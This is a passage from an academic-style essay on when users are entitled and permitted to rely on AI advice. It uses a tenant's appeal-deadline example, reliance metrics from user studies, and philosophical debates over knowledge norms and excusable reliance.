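RAIR is 56% (56/100) and RSR is 60% (36/60). If the researchers had ignored the first answers, they would have reported that volunteers accepted correct advice in 85% of cases (256/300). In 200 of those cases, the volunteers had already answered correctly before they saw the advice.

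The two rates have to be read together. On a yes-or-no question, a volunteer who gives up a right answer has switched to wrong advice, so an RSR of 60% means volunteers switched to wrong advice 40% of the time. They switched to correct advice 56% of the time, so they could tell correct advice from wrong advice to some extent. If they had switched at random, RAIR and RSR would add up to about 100%.

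In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Seeing these words raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR stayed at about 70%.

The first group's RSR of 72% means that they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. They probably just tended to keep their first answers, though Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. The group that saw the highlighted words did somewhat better, switching to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time.

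### What a score based on truth leaves out

RAIR and RSR depend only on which answers are true. A volunteer who switches to correct advice because she likes the typeface scores well, although she is not entitled to believe it. Another volunteer is entitled to believe an assistant with an excellent record, but she scores badly if she accepts advice that is wrong because the legislature changed the period the day before.

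Sensible policies can score badly too. Suppose an AI system is right 99% of the time, a volunteer is right half the time, and nobody can spot the system's errors. Her best policy is to always follow the system, which gives her an RSR of zero.

A volunteer can also switch her answer without relying on the AI. She may see the assistant's "no", count the days again and find her own mistake. She has then established the claim for herself, but the experiment counts her as relying on the AI.

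A score that combines all the cases can rise even if people get no better at judging advice. If the advice is right more often than wrong, people can raise the score just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the share of cases with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

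### Comparison with a rational agent

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests judging reliance by how well the person and the AI were expected to perform, rather than by who turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues' *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows how to calculate this by comparing volunteers with a rational agent who sees the same case, the volunteer's first answer and the AI's advice. The agent knows how often the volunteer and the AI are each right in such cases and follows whichever is right more often.

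In the invented experiment, the volunteers and the assistant disagreed 160 times. Suppose the screen also showed whether parliament had recently amended the statute:

| Disagreements about | Cases | Assistant right | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled statutes | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Recently amended statutes | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The rational agent follows the assistant on settled statutes and the volunteer's first answer on amended ones. She gets 90 right on the settled statutes and 50 on the amended ones, for a total of 140. She follows the assistant in 100 of the 160 disagreements, or 62.5%. The volunteers followed it in 80, or 50%, so by this standard they relied on it too little. They got 92 right, 48 fewer than the agent.

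To find out how much of the shortfall comes from relying too little, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational agent who must follow the AI exactly as often as the volunteers did. She would follow the assistant in 80 of the disagreements about settled statutes, where she could expect 72 right answers. Keeping the first answer in the other 20 would give her 2 more, and keeping it on all the amended statutes would give her 50, for a total of 124. The shortfall therefore has two parts:

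- **Reliance loss**, from following the AI too often or too rarely: 140 − 124 = 16 answers.
- **Discrimination loss**, from following it in the wrong cases: 124 − 92 = 32 answers.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources. Here, always following the assistant would give 100 right answers in the disagreements, so the possible gain is 40 and the losses become 0.4 and 0.8.

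The usual way of counting errors makes it look instead as if the volunteers relied on the AI too much. Over all 400 cases, they ended up agreeing with wrong advice 64 times and rejecting correct advice 44 times. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published research, where a team does worse than the AI alone but most of its errors come from accepting bad advice.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was best, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

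In another study, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour researchers want to measure, since users such as tenants asking about a deadline don't usually write down a guess first.

The rational agent sets a demanding standard, because she knows the success rates in both rows of the table and a volunteer may not. The method is also harder to apply when every case is unique, as with hotel reviews. If researchers treat each review as its own class, the agent in effect knows which answer was right, so the method again scores people by whether the claim was true. Guo and colleagues used this version for their main analysis and confirmed their conclusions with another that groups similar cases,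 though choosing the groups brings back the reference class problem.

Even with good groups, the method compares people's choices, not their reasons. A volunteer who trusted the assistant on settled statutes because the statutes had a green label would make the same choices as the agent.

### Whether people check the sources

A citation lets the tenant check the system's grounds for a claim, but she may take the citation as a reason not to check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) asked 1,417 people in Germany about AI search answers on the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in accuracy, topic, cited sources and whether they carried a disclaimer about verification. Neither citations nor disclaimers made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to.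 People were more likely to verify answers they already doubted.

CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study of chatbot users, reports similar findings. Interviewees took linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. They tended to check an answer if it contradicted their assumptions or if the stakes were high.

The tenant has good reason to check when the stakes are high, but doubt is less reliable at prompting her to check. If she was hoping for 30 days, an answer of "30 days" won't surprise her. A link she hasn't opened can give her some reason to believe the answer, but only a weak one if the system's citations often fail to support its claims, as they did in the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues studied.

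Knor and colleagues measured which answers people would choose to verify. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) instead tracked whether people clicked the links in an AI system's responses. 308 adults in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Four of Theta's eight responses included links, and 189 participants never opened one.

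The linked sources were real and mostly accurate, but when people opened one under a wrong answer, they still got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they opened none. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect who clicks and when.

The layout may matter. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence they could open within the answer. The tenants' service could show the relevant section of the statute under the deadline instead of linking to it.

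### Explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also varied whether Theta explained its answers. The explanations argued for the answer and did not necessarily report how the system had produced it. The table gives the share of cases in which people's answers agreed with Theta's:

| What Theta gave | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
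| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

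The best display also depends on how accurate the system is. When Theta was right half the time, people did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% of the questions right. If the same rates held for a system that was right 96% of the time, they would get 71.7% right with sources alone and 77.6% with sources and explanations. They would then get more questions wrong by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones.

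Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

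This result bears on entitlement because a contradiction on the screen is a defeater the user can see. An ordinary reader could notice that 213 million is about half of 430 million, but people still gave the wrong answer about seven times in ten.

Lumbroso concludes from such findings that readers need something they can check, and cites research in which examples improved people's decisions but lists of influential features did not. The wider evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list both kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. They report better results from second opinions and from methods that make people think before they accept advice.

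### Confidence in the answer

Explanations can also change how confident people are that an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a language model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants could not see.

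They measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The internal probabilities of three models, all now old, scored between 75% and 78%, while people scored about 59% or 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' correctness that the models' explanations did not convey.

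Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers then selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They calculated this from data they had already collected and did not test a system that adjusts its wording as it answers.

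These figures probably understate how well people would do on familiar topics, because most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

Better wording could convey only the information in the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' scores on this measure still mostly fall between 70% and 85% for factual questions. In its example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would lose more than half of its correct answers.

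### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Users, like AI systems, can withhold judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer any of them. They chose details that the AI almost always got wrong.

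In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

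Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% right, so they would have earned more by declining them all. The payments did make people consult the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

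Whether participants were entitled to believe the AI depends on what they knew about it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, people's behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They are right that the tool was unreliable, but someone who had found AI reliable, and had no reason to think that film details were different, might have been entitled to believe the answer. To test entitlement, researchers could tell one group how often the AI was right about such details and see whether that group declined more often.

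### The standard users should meet

If people are bad at telling a system's right answers from its wrong ones, that is evidence about whether they are entitled to believe it, but how much this matters depends on how reliable the system is. If an assistant is right 99.9% of the time, the tenant may be entitled to believe its answers even if she could never spot the one in a thousand that is wrong. If it is right 75% of the time, she needs some way to tell which answers to believe.

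Whether the tenant may rely on the assistant's answer also depends on the theory of testimony. A reductionist would ask what positive reasons she has, and the results suggest that a fluent explanation gives her few. An anti-reductionist who counted the answer as testimony would say that poor discrimination alone does not remove her entitlement. Both views require her to respond to defeaters, which the people who accepted the answer about Brazil failed to do when they had the contradictory figures in front of them.

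The volunteers' situation also differs from the tenant's. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise. An error in such an experiment may cost a few cents, whereas a tenant could lose her home and might check more carefully. The experiments described here also do not test whether a user may rely on a claim, since the volunteers could submit any answer.

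Even perfect data on what tenants do would not settle what they should do. If most people don't open links, a court could conclude that a reasonable customer doesn't have to open them, or that a company should put the correct rule next to the chatbot's answer. A court could also hold professionals to a stricter standard than most people meet, as courts do when they require lawyers to read every case they cite.

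## Finding which condition failed

Suppose a tenant relies on the assistant's claim that she has 30 days to appeal, and the tribunal rejects her appeal as late. The advice service could buy a better database, update the one it has, reword its notices or change its rules, but it may waste the effort if it misjudges the cause.

An auditor needs different evidence for each condition. The auditor can use the assistant's log to check what grounds it had, and the law in force to check whether the claim was true. To find out whether the tenant had authorisation, the auditor has to look at her screen and at what the service and others had told her. The auditor also has to date each finding. If the legislature shortened the period a week after the assistant answered, a claim that was true when the tenant read it was false by the time she filed.

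### The eight cases

In each case below, the assistant answered "30 days" and the tenant relied on it. In the table, her reliance is permissible if she had both entitlement and permission, even if the claim was false. Some philosophers would also require the claim to be true.

| Grounds | True | Authorised | What happened | Her reliance | The system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The assistant read the current statute. She knows its record, and the service lets tenants act on its answers | Permissible, successful | Sound | None |
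| yes | yes | no | The same, but a caseworker must log each deadline first, and she did not ring | Breaks a rule, no harm done | Sound | Changed rule of use, or none if the rule has a good purpose |
| yes | no | yes | The legislature cut the period to 14 days yesterday, and the official database still shows 30 | Permissible, unsuccessful | Good grounds, now out of date | Newer check |
| yes | no | no | The same, but she read this morning that appeal periods had changed | Not permissible, unsuccessful | Good grounds, now out of date | Newer check, and clearer disclosure of the database's date |
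| no | yes | yes | The assistant used a superseded statute despite a notice naming the new act, which kept the period at 30 | Permissible, successful by luck | Faulty | Better sources |
| no | yes | no | The assistant repeated her neighbour's figure, above a line stating that it had searched nothing | Not permissible, successful by luck | Faulty, but labelled | Better sources |
| no | no | yes | An update this morning cut the assistant off from the database, so it guessed. The period is 14 days, and nothing on the screen looks unusual | Permissible, unsuccessful | Faulty | Better sources, and clearer disclosure when a search fails |
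| no | no | no | The same, but the service has banned its use for deadlines because it often gets them wrong | Not permissible, unsuccessful | Faulty | Better sources, and no answers about deadlines until then |

A correct deadline taken from the superseded statute is the hardest failure to find, because the tenant files in time and has no reason to complain. If the service investigates only complaints, it will leave the old act in place until some tenant gets a wrong deadline. The service therefore has to check the sources of some correct answers too.

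When a well-supported answer is out of date because the law has changed, the service needs a more current check, such as a feed of newly passed acts. If such changes are rare, the feed might cost more than it saves.

Alglave and Cousot's diagnoses separate the system's failures into more kinds, but they do not cover what the tenant knew or whether she had permission to act.

### When entitlement and permission come apart

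A tenant without authorisation may lack entitlement, permission or both. In these cases, the assistant has good grounds and its answer is true:

| Entitled | Permitted | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | She knows the assistant's record, but an insurer wants a caseworker to log every deadline | Changed rule of use |
| no | yes | The service lets her act on any answer, but the assistant answered "60 days" when she reworded the question | Clearer disclosure, such as the text of the section beside the answer |
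| no | no | The service has told her that the assistant used to get deadlines wrong, and still bans its use | Disclosure of its improved record, then a changed rule |

If the service published the assistant's accuracy, a doubtful tenant might become entitled to believe its answers, but she would still have to call the caseworker. Dropping the logging rule would let her act on the answers without that call, but it would give her no new reason to believe them.

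Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, recently changed a rule of this kind. According to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*, from 20 October 2026 anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case has to disclose this and check that the material is accurate and relevant. The new rule changed what an applicant has to do before filing an AI's account of a dismissal, but it did not make that account less likely to be true.

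### Whether knowledge is the only condition needed

One could object that the table needs only one column, for whether the tenant knew she had 30 days, because knowledge already requires truth and, on most accounts, justification.

Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes, he compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without authority. Hawthorne and Stanley defend a similar rule for action in *Knowledge and Action*. They argue that when a choice is p-dependent, meaning that the best option depends on whether p is true, a person may treat p as a reason for acting if and only if she knows p.

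The tenant's choice of filing date depends on how long she has to file. If she has 30 days, she can wait until day 20 and find a solicitor first, but if she has 14, she must file sooner.

Hawthorne and Stanley describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. A ticket is worth 50 cents on average, but one owner sells his for a cent because he reasons that it will lose. His premise is 99.99% probable, yet his reasoning is absurd. Their explanation is that he does not know the ticket will lose. They also hold that a doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is prima facie negligent, even if the needle turns out to be safe.

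Their rule still lets people act under uncertainty. A driver who doesn't know where a restaurant is, but thinks it is probably to the left, may turn left as long as her reason is that probability, which she does know. Likewise, the tenant could reason from the premise that the assistant is right about settled statutes 98.9% of the time.

Clayton Littlejohn replies in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* that a true belief is enough to act on if it is not unreasonable. In his example, Audrey repays the ten dollars she owes Coop with genuine money, but neither of them realises that they are in an area full of counterfeit notes. On the usual view of such cases, she does not know that she has repaid him. Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with acting on her belief, since the debt is paid and she had no reason for doubt.

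The tenant whose assistant used the superseded statute is in Audrey's position. She does not know her deadline, for the reason Gettier gave, but she has done nothing wrong. An auditor who recorded only that she lacked knowledge would miss that the assistant was at fault.

The single question also has the same answer in cases that need different remedies. The tenant knows her deadline in the first two rows of the eight-case table, though in the second she has failed to ring a caseworker. In the other six she doesn't know it, and the service might need a new source, a more recent check or a clearer screen. The second row also shows that she can know the deadline without being permitted to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley could accept this, since their rule concerns rational action and not an insurer's requirements. Simion distinguishes epistemic norms from norms with epistemic content. If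 the service told tenants to act only on deadlines they knew, its rule would have epistemic content, but the service could still change it like any other rule of use.

Knowledge may also depend on the stakes. Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows, which seems to commit her to betting on it at any odds. One of their replies is that she can stop knowing something when more depends on whether it is true.

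Suppose the assistant, which is right 96% of the time, gives two tenants the same correct answer about their deadlines. By the earlier calculation, that is accurate enough for a tenant who would lose 20 units by missing the deadline, but not for one who would lose 50. On the stakes-sensitive view, the first might know her deadline while the second does not, although the law and the assistant's grounds are the same for both. An auditor who asked only whether each tenant knew her deadline might look for a fault in the assistant, when the difference was in how much each tenant had to lose.

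### Whether truth can guide anyone

The tenant can check the answer against the law only by getting more evidence. If someone advised her to rely only on true claims, she could do no more than look for well-supported ones. Schwarz argues similarly, against Hawthorne and Stanley, that people often do not know which action will turn out best, and that all they can reasonably do is weigh the evidence and choose an option with a good chance of success and fairly minor downsides.

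This is right when the user is deciding whether to rely on the claim. But she usually cannot see the assistant's grounds either, so the same argument would remove system-side justification from the list. Both conditions can still guide people who have more information than she does.

For example, the lawyer had to compare the assistant's answers with the law to calculate that it was right 96% of the time. If she had recorded only whether each answer had good grounds, an answer from an out-of-date official database would have counted as a success, and she would have had no reason to recommend a newer check.

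Truth also matters to bystanders. In another of Littlejohn's examples, a prison guard has orders to shoot escaping prisoners and reasonably mistakes Tobias for one. A second guard knows that Tobias is an actor preparing for a role. Littlejohn argues that the second guard may use mace to stop the first, because the first ought not to shoot, however reasonable his mistake. Likewise, a caseworker who hears about the new act should warn a tenant who is relying on "30 days", even though the tenant has reasoned well from what she knows.

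### Whether the system's reliability is the user's entitlement

According to process reliabilism, a reliable process justifies both the assistant's answer and the tenant's belief. If she believes every answer the assistant gives about deadlines, her beliefs about them are true exactly as often as its answers are. System-side justification and entitlement then seem to be the same thing.

Tenants can misread a correct answer. Suppose the assistant is right about 98.9% of deadlines under settled statutes, and one tenant in ten mistakes the calendar days it gives for working days. About 89% of the tenants then believe the right deadline (0.989 × 0.9). The service could improve this figure by printing the date instead of the number of days, without changing the assistant's accuracy.

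The tenant and the assistant also differ in their reasons for doubt, such as the cousin's remark about a parody. Goldman's version of reliabilism already allows for this, since it takes into account the other processes available to the believer, and the tenant's differ from the assistant's. An audience can also be in a better position than its source. The pupils of Lackey's creationist teacher are entitled to believe a theory that she rejects.

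*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* considers doctors who use an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will recur. Such systems are often very reliable, but the paper argues that opacity still undermines the doctors' knowledge, because the stakes are high, the system could be malfunctioning and the doctors cannot check its output.

Hila grants that language models pass on information reliably, but holds that to have reflective knowledge, people who cannot follow the basis for a claim must consistently evaluate how reliable its source is. A tenant who never considers whether the assistant is reliable fails this requirement, even if the assistant is excellent.

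A reliabilist could still merge the two conditions by ignoring reasons for doubt and considering only tenants who copy answers exactly. The service then could not record that the assistant was good but its screen was confusing.

### Whether the division lets providers blame users

A provider might welcome a separate column for the user's failures, because it could then blame the user for relying on a bad answer. Something like this happened to Inland Fireworks, a New South Wales business that wanted to challenge the seizure of fireworks worth 80,000 Australian dollars. It asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission and got the wrong email address.

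Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the company sent its application a day before the deadline and got no notice that it had not arrived. The commissioner, Julian Arndt, refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. He said the case demonstrated the risk of relying on a chatbot without enough verification. The company also faces an estimated cost of more than $100,000 to destroy the fireworks.

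Arndt's criticism of the company does not mean ChatGPT was blameless. He had to decide whether to accept the application, and he could do that without deciding whether ChatGPT had good grounds for the address or who should pay for the mistake. In Air Canada's case, the tribunal did have to decide who should pay, and it ruled that the airline should.

If investigators asked only whether the user's reliance was reasonable, they could stop as soon as they found that it wasn't, which would suit a provider that wanted to avoid blame. With the eight-case table, they must reach a verdict on the system in every row. In the last row, the tenant ignored a ban and the assistant guessed, and her fault neither excuses the assistant's guessing nor corrects it.

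Disclaimers are a greater danger. If the service forbade tenants to act on any answer, all 40 errors in the lawyer's sample would fall in rows where the tenant lacked authorisation, even though the answers would be no better. An auditor can guard against this by counting the system's failures before looking at what the service told its users, and by refusing to accept a disclaimer as the remedy for a bad source. The table still doesn't show who should bear the loss, which depends on the law, any contract, and who could have prevented the loss most easily.

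### Permissible and excusable reliance

If a tenant relies on a claim without authorisation, her reliance is not permissible, but it may be excusable, meaning that she does not deserve blame. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of someone who puts sugar in tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. We should excuse that person, though nobody would say that poisoning the tea was right.

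Suppose the service emails tenants that they may not use the assistant for deadlines, but the email goes to one tenant's spam folder. She doesn't have permission to act on "30 days", but her reliance is excusable. Another tenant misses a warning on the screen because she has been up all night with a sick child. She too may not deserve blame, even if she wasn't entitled to rely on the claim. In both cases, the service should find a better way to reach its users. When reliance was permissible, the user did nothing that needs correcting.

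Courts also have to decide which mistakes to excuse. In US federal civil cases, a party normally has 30 days to file a notice of appeal, but a court can extend the deadline for "excusable neglect". The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine did so in its *Order on Motion to Extend Time to File Notice of Appeal* because the delay resulted from the attorney's excusable neglect.

Other courts have been stricter. In *Darter, In re--Gould v. Liebl-Weaver* (2025), an Oklahoma bankruptcy court refused to excuse a lawyer who had miscalculated the deadline after misunderstanding clear and accessible rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey did not accept confusion about the appeal process as a good reason for delay, even from a man without a lawyer. A tenant who blamed an AI system for her late appeal might be refused too if the rule was easy to find.

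Hawthorne and Stanley use excuses to defend their rule, which requires knowledge. They argue that someone who acts on a reasonable but false belief needs an excuse because she has broken that rule. The late appeal suggests another explanation. The tenant needs an excuse because she broke the rule about filing dates. Her reliance on the assistant may have been permissible, and it may be what excuses her lateness.

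### Whether truth is a condition of permission or of success

The argument for making truth a condition of permissible reliance starts with what counts as a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Iris, who is at a bar with a glass of petrol in front of her. There is a reason for her not to drink it, whether or not she is aware of that reason. Likewise, if the period is now 14 days, there is a strong reason for the tenant to file by day 14. On the view that only facts can be reasons, "I have 30 days" cannot be the tenant's reason for waiting, because it is false.

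Ordinary criticism also seems to depend on whether a belief is true. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine Hannah leading a friend down the wrong street to a restaurant on a hunch. The friend objects that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. Littlejohn changes the story so that Hannah relies on an excellent memory, but the restaurant has moved after a fire. The criticism still sounds natural. In his second version, her memory is right, but rivals have planted newspaper stories, which she hasn't seen, saying that the restaurant has moved. Now the criticism sounds out of place. On the usual view, Hannah lacks knowledge in both of Littlejohn's versions, so the truth of her belief seems to explain the difference.

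People harmed by someone else's reasonable mistake may also have a fair complaint. In another example from Hawthorne and Stanley, a woman whose husband has gone missing in a war remarries after five years, reasonably assuming he is dead. When he returns, he can still object that she did not know he was dead. Some philosophers go further and hold that a belief must be true to be justified. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, names John McDowell and Williamson among them.

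Suppose two tenants read the same answer from the same database, one the day before the legislature cut the period and one the day after. They have the same evidence and do the same thing. If truth is a condition of permissible reliance, only the second has done something impermissible, even though she could not have avoided it by using her evidence better. This is a reason to treat truth as a condition of successful reliance instead.

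The same problem arises for a good policy. In the lawyer's figures, 838 of 840 answers were right when the statute was settled and the ruling did not come by weekend post. At the costs assumed earlier, tenants in such cases should rely on the assistant without checking. If users were permitted to rely only on true claims, this policy would lead to two violations that nobody could have identified in advance without checks that were not worth making.

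A claim's truth is also not enough to justify relying on it. *Justification conformity and the norm of belief* (2020) argues that a belief is justified only if the believer conforms to a norm for sufficient reasons that nothing defeats. The tenant who accepted her neighbour's figure, despite the line stating that the assistant had searched nothing, relied on a true claim without good reason.

On balance, truth is a condition for successful reliance rather than permissible reliance. When we call reliance permissible, we are judging the user's conduct, and a change in the law that she had no reason to suspect does not make her conduct worse. This view can also explain most of the considerations that support the other view. The caseworker should still warn the tenant, and the appeal is still late, because both depend on what the law is and not on whether the tenant did anything wrong.

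It also fits both sides of a dispute that *Externalism Explained* describes. "Veritists" think belief aims only at truth, while "gnostics" think it aims at knowledge. Both would say the tenant's false belief misses its aim, but a person can miss an aim without breaking a rule.

Someone with authority can still permit users to rely on a claim only if it is true. The service could allow its caseworkers to act only on correct deadlines and hold them responsible for any error. This would settle responsibility in advance, but it would not help a caseworker recognise a wrong deadline.

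A user may no longer rely on a claim once she learns it is false, even if relying on it was permissible before. If a caseworker tells the tenant on day 12 that the filing period is now 14 days, the tenant has two days left to file, however good her reasons were for believing she had 30.
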